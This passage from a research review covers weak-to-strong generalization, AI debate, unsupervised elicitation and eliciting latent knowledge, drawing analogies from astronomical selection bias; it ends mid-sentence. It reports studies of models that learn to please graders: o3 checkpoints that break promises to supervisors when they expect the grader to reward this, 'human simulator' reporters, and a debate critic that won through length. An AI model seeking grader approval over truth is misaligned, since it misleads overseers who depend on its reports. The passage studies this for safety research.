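The main objection to this approach is that a student may learn to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. Suppose that overseers approve every well-written proof and reject every badly written one, and that their labels are correct 80% of the time. A model that grades proofs by their writing matches all of these labels, while a model that grades them by their mathematics matches only 80%. Ordinary training favours the first model, and does so more strongly with more labels of the same kind.

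Burns and colleagues found signs of this. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding that moment required true labels. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors.

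Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, and the confidence loss reduced copying further. That is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem:

- **Errors may be easier to copy.** Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. The students in the experiment had no such practice in predicting the mistakes of small models.
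- **Knowledge may be harder to bring out.** The students had probably seen people do similar tasks well in their pretraining text. Abilities beyond the human level would not appear there so directly.

Burns and colleagues tested the second point with an image model pretrained on unlabelled pictures. It did much better than the weak classifier that supervised it, which shows that a weak supervisor can bring out an ability that the pretraining data never demonstrated, at least for recognising objects. On the first point, they ran initial experiments with different kinds of supervisor error. Students generalised better when the errors were harder to copy, and the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to copy. However, they note that people may make different kinds of errors from small models.

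The researchers also checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods, which a real overseer could not do. To limit the effect, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later.

### Supervisors working on unfamiliar data

In those experiments, the supervisor learned from the same kind of data that it later labelled. An overseer who understands easy cases but has to label hard ones is in a worse position. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested something closer to this by training a supervisor on ordinary photographs and then having it label photographs with one of 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student performed worse than its supervisor.

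Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much to trust each one:

1. Find the examples on which all the supervisors agree, and train the student on these first, with every supervisor weighted equally.
2. Move on to all the examples, using the combined label $\sum_i \theta_i f_i(x)$, where $f_i$ is supervisor $i$'s prediction and the weights $\theta_i$ add up to 1.
3. Alternate between adjusting the student and adjusting the weights, each time reducing the difference between the student's predictions and the combined labels.

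Without the first step, an untrained student could reduce the difference by giving most weight to whichever supervisor it happened to resemble. When the step was included, the student usually gave the highest weight to the most accurate supervisor, even without any true labels.

The researchers tested RAVEN on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from different years. The table shows average accuracy.

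| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor alone | 45.6% |
| Student with one supervisor | 46.8% |
| Student with three supervisors, equal weights | 49.7% |
| Student with three supervisors, RAVEN | 51.5% |
| Student with true labels | 81.2% |

RAVEN raised the average PGR from 10.4% to 16.1%. The paper reports this as a 55% improvement, but most of the gap to true labels remained. Using three supervisors instead of one helped more than learning the weights did. Results were better on customer reviews written by new people, where RAVEN raised one student from 68.6% to 71.1%, close to the 72.2% that student reached with true labels.

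The supervisors in the main tests differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that these differences capture the variety among human experts. When supervisors share a misconception, their agreement is also weak evidence, because the student would learn the misconception in the first step.

*Trust Functions* (2026) also treats the task as deciding which weak labels to trust, and warns that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student model's training when the data shift. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, few examples or rewards that the model generates itself. In models that generalized, training reward and performance on other tests rose together for a long period. Models that quickly reached the maximum reward had mostly memorized the training data.

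### The limits of refinement

Another way to use weak labels is label refinement, in which the strong model corrects them before training. The model sees some weakly labelled examples along with a question and produces a new label for that question. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, neither direct training on weak labels nor refinement reaches the right answer, however much data there is.

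They assume that a model's answer depends on a hidden concept $k$, such as a style or a way of approaching the task. The strong model can already answer under each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions, which is a form of concept shift. The weak labels reflect the right proportions, but their answers are flawed. Training directly on these labels therefore teaches the strong model some of the flaws.

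Refinement uses the strong model's own answers, so it avoids those flaws, but the model has to infer the concept from the weak examples. The refined labels follow

$$q_{\text{refined}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\,\hat q(k \mid x),$$

where $\hat q(k \mid x)$ is how often the model infers concept $k$. If the task always calls for concept A and the model infers B 10% of the time, then 10% of the refined labels come from the wrong concept. Producing more labels in this way doesn't lower that share.

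Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised procedure that does reach the right answer. It identifies the concepts separately in the strong model's data and in the weak labels, matches them, and combines the strong model's answers with the proportions in the weak labels. The procedure requires the concepts to be distinct enough to match.

In a small experiment, the researchers taught GPT-4o-mini a persona using answers from weaker models. Direct training on those answers made the model less accurate, while refinement preserved its accuracy but transferred the persona incompletely. A simplified version of the ideal procedure preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. The researchers assumed that the model's answers were a mixture of two personas, which made the personas easy to separate, and they say their procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.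 Other theoretical work, with different assumptions, finds that direct training on weak labels is enough.

### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispense with the supervisor. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that makes the most sense as a whole to a pretrained model. It scores a labelled set $D$ by

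$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The second, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked correct. Without it, giving every example the same label could score well, since each label would be easy to predict.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

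1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if that gives a higher score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises by some amount $\Delta$. If the score falls, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time, so that the search accepts fewer bad changes as it goes on.

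The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the finished labels, using the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks.

| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a word problem correct? | True | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a popular misconception? | True | 92.0% | 90.9% |
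| Which of two assistant replies is better? | One person's choice | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | True | 80.5% | 79.7% |

People labeled only about 60% of the blog posts correctly, so on that task ICM brought out an ability that human labels could not have taught well. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't directly measure what people prefer.

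ICM's labels also trained better models than equally accurate labels with random errors. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels better match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, accuracy alone does not show how useful a set of labels will be.

The same property limits the method, which can find only a concept that already stands out to the model. In one test, the researchers preferred whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance because nothing in the unlabelled poems revealed this preference. It would be worse for an overseer if the model settled on a related concept, such as what most people would accept as true. Stress tests in 2026 explored this risk. On the misconceptions test, starting from true labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting from random ones, so a few trusted labels may not be a safeguard.

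### Helping people judge hard cases

Overseers can also try to improve the hard labels by giving the human judge help from AI. In debate, a method from 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each debater is meant to expose errors in the other's case that the judge would otherwise miss.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and several language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each had one true and one false answer. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after they saw the arguments.

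| Judge | Form of help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | One AI adviser, arguing for a set answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why some groups started below the 50% expected from guessing. Debate corrected many of them, but a single adviser did not help. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing, so voting was simpler and more accurate.

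These labels would still be poor training data. If the errors were random, a judgment that is right 57.6% of the time would be worth about 2% of a perfect label, and a weighted vote about 9%. People's confidence helps identify the better labels. Among people who had seen a debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 75% for those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, who made up just over a quarter of the group.

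In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky (2026) finds that debate helps AI judges only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so longer debates may not be worthwhile. Cooperation may suit the weakest judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step, which improved results by 6.3% over debate for the weakest judge but lowered them by about 3% for stronger ones.

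Better judgments can also produce better-trained models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. The trained model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and at 74.7% when it also saw a critique. Training with true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critique closed 45% of the gap. The critic had a word limit because in early trials it won nearly every time by writing at length.

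Assistance can also mislead people. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked court filings with an AI assistant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but sometimes relied on it too much. The paper suggests using assistants for tasks where checking an answer is faster than producing one, but for many hard questions checking is not faster.

### Combining better labels with better generalization

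Scalable oversight improves the labels, while weak-to-strong methods help a model learn more than its labels contain. Burns and colleagues call the two complementary. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Ansh argues that researchers should treat them as one field, compare them on the same tasks and combine them freely.

In one proposed combination, a person asks a model to criticise two answers, then compares them and reports a confidence level. The developer trains a reward model either on the confident comparisons alone or on all of them with a confidence loss. Carro and colleagues' results give some support to the first option, since confident judgments were more accurate. But people are probably least confident about the hardest questions, so keeping only confident judgments would bring back some of the original selection bias.

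The post also questions whether developers need to move from easy cases to hard ones. Some fields, perhaps including cryptography, may be as hard as AI safety research but easier to check. Developers could train a model on reliable labels from such a field and rely on it to generalize to a different subject of similar difficulty. The equivalent in astronomy would be training on faint objects of another kind that have trustworthy labels.

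Both approaches face a further problem if a model deliberately works against its overseers, because it could behave well wherever people can check it and badly elsewhere. Researchers can test an oversight method against this by having one team train models to defeat it. Ansh is unsure how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on an adversarial model, but thinks this test is probably too harsh for many of them. For example, some of these methods analyse a model's internal workings, so the test must let the attacking team shape those workings. A real adversarial model probably could not do this to the same extent. A commenter on the post predicts that some forms of scalable oversight will pass the test but that no weak-to-strong method can.

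## Whether the same rule assigns labels to easy and hard cases

Most of these remedies learn a rule from labelled cases and apply it to unlabelled ones, so they work only if the same rule holds for both. Researchers disagree about how safe that assumption is.

For reweighting, the assumption has an exact form. Let $s = 1$ if a case has a label and $s = 0$ if it has none. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(y \mid x, s=1) = P(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y)}{P(s=1 \mid x)}.$$

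Reweighting requires that, among cases with the same observed features $x$, each class is equally likely to get a label. Otherwise there is concept shift. A programming error in the 2010 supernova challenge broke this condition by making Type Ia supernovae more likely to be labelled.

### Galaxies whose spectra are hard to read

Hartley, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of spectroscopic incompleteness in direct calibration of redshift distributions*, measured the damage for galaxy redshifts, where astronomers had been using Lima and colleagues' nearest-neighbour weights. They simulated the whole process of collecting labels, including the people who read the spectra:

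1. They took galaxies from a simulated sky and computed the spectra that four real surveys would have recorded, with noise and the glow of the night sky.
2. Eight people examined 12,000 of these spectra. They gave each one a redshift and a confidence flag, from 0 for a guess to 4 for certainty.
3. A random forest learned to predict the flags and extended them to the full set of about 75,600 spectra.
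4. The researchers kept the galaxies with a flag of 3 or more (at least 95% certain), as cosmologists usually do.
5. They weighted these galaxies to match the colours and brightness of a target sample like that of the Dark Energy Survey, then compared the mean redshifts.

They used the true redshifts throughout, so misread spectra could not cause any of the error. The table shows the error that remained after weighting, next to the uncertainty of the method the survey actually used.

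| Redshift range | Error in the mean | Error using only the flags people gave | Uncertainty of the survey's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.43 | +0.004 | +0.005 | 0.016 |
| 0.43–0.63 | +0.020 | +0.018 | 0.013 |
| 0.63–0.9 | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.011 |
| 0.9–1.3 | −0.057 | −0.045 | 0.022 |

These errors matter because the full survey will need uncertainties about five times smaller than those in the last column. When the researchers kept even the least certain spectra, weighting brought the error below 0.01 in every range. Most of the large error in the farthest range therefore comes from discarding the doubtful spectra.

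Suppose that 100 galaxies have the same colour and brightness, 60 of them at redshift 0.9 and 40 at redshift 1.2. At 1.2, the features that reveal a redshift fall among bright emission lines from the night sky, so people get a secure redshift for 90% of the nearer galaxies but only 30% of the farther ones. The labelled set then contains 54 near galaxies and 12 far ones, with a mean redshift of 0.95, while the true mean is 1.02. Weighting can't correct this, because all 66 labelled galaxies have the same colour and brightness and so get the same weight.

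Researchers cannot detect the error from the data either. The 34 galaxies without a secure redshift could all be near or all be far, so the true mean could lie anywhere from 0.94 to 1.04. Hartley and colleagues conclude that the problem is formally undefined when labels are missing for reasons related to redshift. More elaborate statistical methods may be less sensitive to this problem, but they cannot solve it without the missing information.

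A related error arises when astronomers choose targets using a measurement that the main survey lacks. One of the four surveys, VIPERS, used brightness in an ultraviolet filter to avoid nearby galaxies. The Dark Energy Survey's weights cannot account for that filter. Relying heavily on VIPERS shifted mean redshifts by up to 0.04, and a mix of surveys similar to the one the Dark Energy Survey actually used shifted them by about 0.015.

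Hartley and colleagues considered three ways to reduce the bias:

- **Accepting less certain redshifts.** This lowers the bias but lets in wrong labels. Earlier work had found that 2% of wrong redshifts could distort a key measurement of dark energy by more than 10%.
- **Discarding ambiguous galaxies.** Removing the kinds of galaxy whose redshifts vary widely at a given colour works, but it would cost 60% to 70% of the farthest group.
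- **Correcting the bias by simulation.** An accurate correction requires knowing the true mix of galaxies, which is what astronomers are trying to find out.

The Dark Energy Survey avoided the problem by calibrating on a field where every galaxy had a fairly good redshift estimate from many filters. It accepted somewhat less precise labels in order to cover all the galaxies, much as an AI developer does when training on imperfect labels for hard cases.

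Confidence can distort the labels for AI systems in the same way. Suppose reviewers see 100 proofs that look alike, half of them sound, and record a verdict only when they feel sure. If they feel sure about 45 of the sound proofs and 15 of the flawed ones, 75% of the labelled proofs are sound. Even if every verdict is correct, a model trained on them will be too likely to accept proofs of this kind.

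### Truth and approval

With a language model, the labels can be accurate and free of selection bias and still leave the rule open. One rule that fits the easy cases is to give the true answer. Another is to give the answer that a person would approve. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, and easy cases are easy because people judge them correctly. Let $t(x)$ be the true answer and $h(x)$ the approved one. If $t(x) = h(x)$ for every labelled case, then

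$$\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell\big(t(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big)$$

for any weights $w$. No weighting of the easy cases can favour one rule over the other.

If people mislabel some questions, giving harder questions more weight can favour a model that predicts what people will approve over one that gives the true answer. Suppose 90% of the labelled questions are simple, with 1% of their labels wrong, and 10% are moderately hard, with 10% of their labels wrong. A model that always gives the true answer fails to match 1.9% of the labels, or 5.5% if a developer reweights the two groups to count equally. A model that predicts what people will approve can match every label under either weighting.

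*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, develops this argument using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The system's developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

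People can train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and they hope that it generalizes to complicated ones. Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" finds where the predictor represents the diamond and translates that into an answer. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and the training set has no such scenes.

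Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two. A person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with it and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get those scenes wrong. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could devise would get them right and still miss tricks that no person understands. AI assistance lets people label harder scenes, but a reporter could then imitate an assisted person.

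### Whether truth is the simpler rule

Training tends to find rules that fit the data and are simple for the model to learn, and answering truthfully may be one of them. A direct translator only has to locate a few concepts that the predictor already represents, while a human simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything they see. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that training on easy questions would produce the direct translator.

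They object that this advantage may disappear as models grow. The difficulty of imitating a person depends on the person, so it stays the same. But translation may get harder, because a more capable predictor could represent the world in terms less like human ones. If it tracked individual atoms, for example, finding the diamond in its internal state would take a long calculation. Penalising slow reporters might help, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They could not rule this out and left it for further research.

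The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. In one proposal's example, a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames. A human simulator would suddenly change its answer at that point, while a direct translator would answer almost as before, so developers could penalise sudden changes. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so a direct translator would also have to change its answer suddenly.

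The Center rejects a method if it can imagine even one way the method could fail, so these counterexamples show only that training is not guaranteed to find the true rule. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that truth is easy to find. The researchers fine-tuned 96 models, each on one of 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. In one addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

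In Alice's prompts, "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" are the same, so the probes could have learned either, but they mostly learned the correct answer. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels and one trained on true labels for Alice's hard questions. It recovered 89% across questions of all difficulties. Results varied between subjects, and the method recovered only 40% on one set of science questions.

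Two features of the experiment made the truth easier to find. The models had recently been fine-tuned to give correct answers to Alice's questions, including hard ones, which encouraged them to represent those answers. Bob's mistakes also followed artificial rules, whereas human errors may be easier for a model to copy, as Burns and colleagues warned. The models were small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters.

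*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers further support. It trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions that Hase and colleagues drew on. With an eight-billion-parameter model, these probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. However, examiners' approved answers to such questions are nearly always true, so a probe that detected approval rather than truth could have scored just as well.

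Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models on 69 changes between training and test data. By default, the models favoured answers in the style of typical internet text rather than learning to judge whether an answer followed instructions. Methods that used the models' internal representations generalized better but still often failed.

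### Stress tests by Canavan and colleagues

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of easy-to-hard and label-free methods have been too favorable to the methods. In a typical test, no feature of the data stands out more than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can answer every question. The researchers removed each of these advantages in turn.

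The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and no training after pretraining. The models judged each claim without first reasoning in writing. The table lists the main methods. A probe compares the model's activations when "yes" follows a claim with its activations when "no" does.

| Method | How it works | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Asks the model directly | None |
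| Bootstrapped prompting | Puts the model's own earlier labels in the prompt as examples, over several rounds | None |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Finds a direction in the activations that gives "yes" and "no" confident, opposite scores | None |
| Principal components (PCA) | Finds the direction in which the difference between "yes" and "no" varies most | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns from statements about which of two numbers is larger | Easy cases |
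| Combined probe | Minimises the CCS loss on hard cases and the ordinary loss on easy ones | Easy cases |
| Ensembles | Add up 128 or 256 random or PCA probes, weighted by agreement with each other or success on easy cases | None or easy cases |

Bootstrapped prompting is a cheaper relative of Internal Coherence Maximization and produces labels of similar accuracy.

#### Cues more prominent than truth

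For the first challenge, the models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a word problem. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution at random changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense changed it by less than 2. The professor's opinion is unrelated to which solution is correct in this test, but it resembles the approval that a human simulator would follow.

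Cues that occur naturally in the data caused similar problems. In one test, the researchers asked whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct. For every method except the PCA ensembles, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. In a second test, they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. For every method except bootstrapped prompting, the answers matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

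*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) had given a theoretical reason to expect this from CCS by proving that features other than knowledge can satisfy the consistency condition CCS relies on. For example, if the professor agrees with a claim, the professor disagrees with its opposite, so "what the professor believes" is just as consistent as "what is true".

#### Unbalanced training data

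The second challenge simulates a search for rare failures. Each example was a safe or malicious sequence of ten computer commands, and the researchers varied the share of safe sequences in the training data. When that share was 99% or 100%, no method that learned from this data had an AUC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used this data, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

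Because the probe had learned only from comparisons of numbers, the 0.87 is evidence that larger models may have a representation of truth that carries over to very different tasks. But the same probe was not reliable on the other challenges.

CCS and PCA did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions to word problems than when trained on balanced data. When trained only on incorrect solutions, they did as well as with balanced data, or better, which surprised the researchers.

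#### Questions without a right answer

The third challenge mixed solutions to word problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and scores near the middle to the opinions. The researchers measured this by

$$R = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2},$$

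where $G$ and $P$ are the scores for mathematics and politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their means. $R$ is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and 80% if the means are equal but the mathematics scores have four times the variance. Every method without true labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well, with an AUC above 0.8.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, further explains that some methods that use no labels had learned to tell mathematics from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every liberal answer correct.

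#### Partial help from combining methods

The combined probes and ensembles were meant to overcome these problems. A label-free method can find several prominent features in the hard cases, and the easy labels can then rule out the wrong ones. This sometimes helped. The PCA ensembles, for instance, did not rely on political leaning when classifying factual correctness, but they still relied on the toxicity cue in the online comments. No method did well on all three challenges.

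Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and they call some of their data unrealistic, especially the mix of mathematics and politics. A model that could reason before answering might also be better at resisting a professor's mistaken hint. Even so, the tests weaken the claim that pretraining makes truth the natural rule. Truth seems to be one of several prominent features, and which one a method finds depends on what else is in the data.

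### How further training can favour the grader

Even if pretraining favours truth, reinforcement learning can change that, because it trains models on a grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such models do what their developers want or what they expect the grader to reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers made them conflict:

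1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They generated a matching set with the two preferences exchanged.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and compared how often each copy broke it.

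If a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the preferences of the grader or the leadership, the two copies should act alike. The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
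|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly adopted whichever coding style they believed the grader preferred, although the trend was stronger in some tests than others. Before applying the method to o3, the researchers checked it on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

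These results concern obedience to a grader, not factual truth, and they come from a model without the safety training that a released model would have. They show that a model can learn to follow a grader's approval even when its training was never meant to teach that. Adding more training tasks may not correct this, because a model that predicts its grader's approval well will score highly on those too.

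### Testing a particular task

For the galaxies, astronomers could settle the question with a simple but expensive experiment. They would take a random sample of those without secure redshifts and observe them for longer, or with an instrument that covers other wavelengths. In the small example above, they would find a mean redshift of 1.15 for the 34 missing galaxies, compared with 0.95 for the labelled galaxies of the same colour and brightness. If the two means agreed, weighting would be safe for such galaxies.

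For an AI task such as grading proofs, developers could do the following:

1. Collect hard cases whose true answers are known, for example from formal proof checking.
2. Ask people like the intended overseers to judge them without seeing those answers.
3. Set aside the cases that the people got wrong.
4. Train the model on easy cases only, then see which answer it gives on the cases set aside.
5. Train a second copy on true labels for other hard cases, to check that the model is able to judge such cases at all.

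Step 3 matters because models that follow different rules can have the same overall accuracy. Suppose people judge 90% of the hard cases correctly. A model that perfectly predicts their approval will score 90%, and so will a model that follows the true rule but makes random errors 10% of the time. On the cases that people got wrong, the first model will score zero and the second about 90%. A set of 1,000 hard cases would include about 100 of these, enough to tell the two rules apart easily. If the model trained on easy labels fails on these cases and the second copy succeeds, the model was capable of learning the true rule but learned a different one from the easy labels.

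Developers could repeat the test with a misleading hint from an authority, since a model might ignore ordinary people's mistakes but follow an expert's. Højmark and colleagues' method works even for tasks with no known answers, because it requires only two copies of the model with opposite beliefs about what the grader wants. It can reveal that a model gives the answers it expects the grader to approve, but a model that passes may still be following some other wrong rule.

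## Whether the easy cases overlap with the hard ones

Even if a single rule assigns every label, the labelled cases show how it applies only in the regions they cover. Suppose 37% of targets resemble labelled cases, and a classifier is wrong about 10% of those. The labels alone put no limit on its errors among the other 63%, so its overall error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 67%. Any narrower estimate depends on an assumption about how the two regions are related.

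A very small chance of getting a label satisfies the formal condition for overlap but can leave a region with almost no labels.

### Supernovae with almost no labels

Autenrieth and colleagues used five strata for StratLearn on the reissued challenge data, and these show how thinly a labelled set can cover the target set. The table combines the last three strata. A group's weight is its share of the target set divided by its share of the labelled set.

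| Stratum | Labelled | Target | Weight | Type Ia among labelled | Type Ia among targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most likely to be confirmed) | 958 | 3,306 | 0.19 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 120 | 4,144 | 1.9 | 23% | 22% |
| 3 to 5 | 24 | 12,766 | 29 | 50% | 14% |

More than one in five supernovae in stratum 1 has a label, but only about one in 530 in strata 3 to 5.

Suppose that an astronomer reweights the labelled set and gives every supernova in a group the same weight. The 24 supernovae from the last three strata then carry 63% of the total weight, and each counts 154 times as much as one from stratum 1. The effective sample size measures what this costs:

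$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all the weights are the same, and it falls as a few labels carry more of the total weight. Here it is about 59, out of 1,102 labels, so a weighted error rate would be roughly as uncertain as one measured on 59 randomly chosen supernovae. If the true rate were 20%, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if all 1,102 labels had equal weight. Separate weights for strata 3, 4 and 5, which contain 13, 7 and 4 labelled supernovae, would lower the effective sample size to about 47.

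The 24 supernovae also represent their region poorly, since half are Type Ia, compared with 14% of the targets there. With these weights, the labelled set would appear to be 45% Type Ia, twice the true share of 22%.

For the 12,766 targets in the last three strata, which make up 63% of the target set, StratLearn relied on these 24 labels and 120 borrowed from stratum 2. Five out of six labels therefore came from outside those strata, so its success there depended on extrapolation.

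The extrapolation worked. StratLearn's AUC of 0.958 means that it misordered 4.2% of the pairs of one Type Ia and one non-Ia supernova. In about 28% of the pairs, both supernovae belong to strata 3 to 5. Even if all the misordered pairs were among these, the AUC within the three strata would still be about 0.85. On the original 2010 data, the last stratum had no labelled supernovae, and StratLearn's overall AUC was still close to the AUC achieved with a representative training set.

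Similarly, in the wine experiment, 1,298 of the 1,599 red wines fell in a stratum without any white wines. StratLearn scored them with a model trained on the white wines in the neighbouring stratum, and StratLearn's overall error was well below that of a model trained on all the white wines.

The labels did not guarantee these results. The supernova simulation used the same models of explosions at every distance, so the rule that worked for stratum 2 had a good chance of working further out. If some type of supernova occurred only at large distances, the same procedure would misclassify it, and the errors would not show up in the confirmed set. Autenrieth and colleagues could check that labelled and target supernovae had similar features in strata 1 and 2, but the other strata had too few labels to check this.

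### Cases that contain both easy and hard patterns

Whether the easy and hard cases overlap also depends on how one describes them. The easy and hard problems in Sun and colleagues' MATH experiment do not overlap in difficulty level. But a solution to a level 5 problem can include steps that also appear in level 2 solutions, and a model might use those shared steps to generalize from one level to the other.

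Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, use a similar idea to explain how a strong model can outperform the weak supervisor that labels its training data. They assume each case has two sets of features, $x = [x_{\text{easy}}, x_{\text{hard}}]$. Both models can use the easy patterns, but only the strong one can use the hard ones. A case may contain an easy pattern, a hard pattern, or both, and the overlap density is the share of cases that contain both. Overlap here is a property of individual cases, whereas the condition on propensity scores compares the labelled set with the target set.

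Suppose a weak grader can spot arithmetic slips but not invalid arguments. It correctly rejects a proof that has both faults, because of the slip. A strong model trained on this grader's labels then has an example of an invalid argument marked as wrong. With enough of these examples, it can learn to reject invalid arguments even when the arithmetic is correct. The model learns little from proofs with an invalid argument and no slip, because the grader's labels for them are unreliable. Only the overlap cases, where a proof has both faults, are therefore useful examples of invalid arguments, however large the rest of the training set is.

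Shin and colleagues prove a bound on the strong model's error rate $E$ for hard-only cases of a given class. In simplified notation, it is

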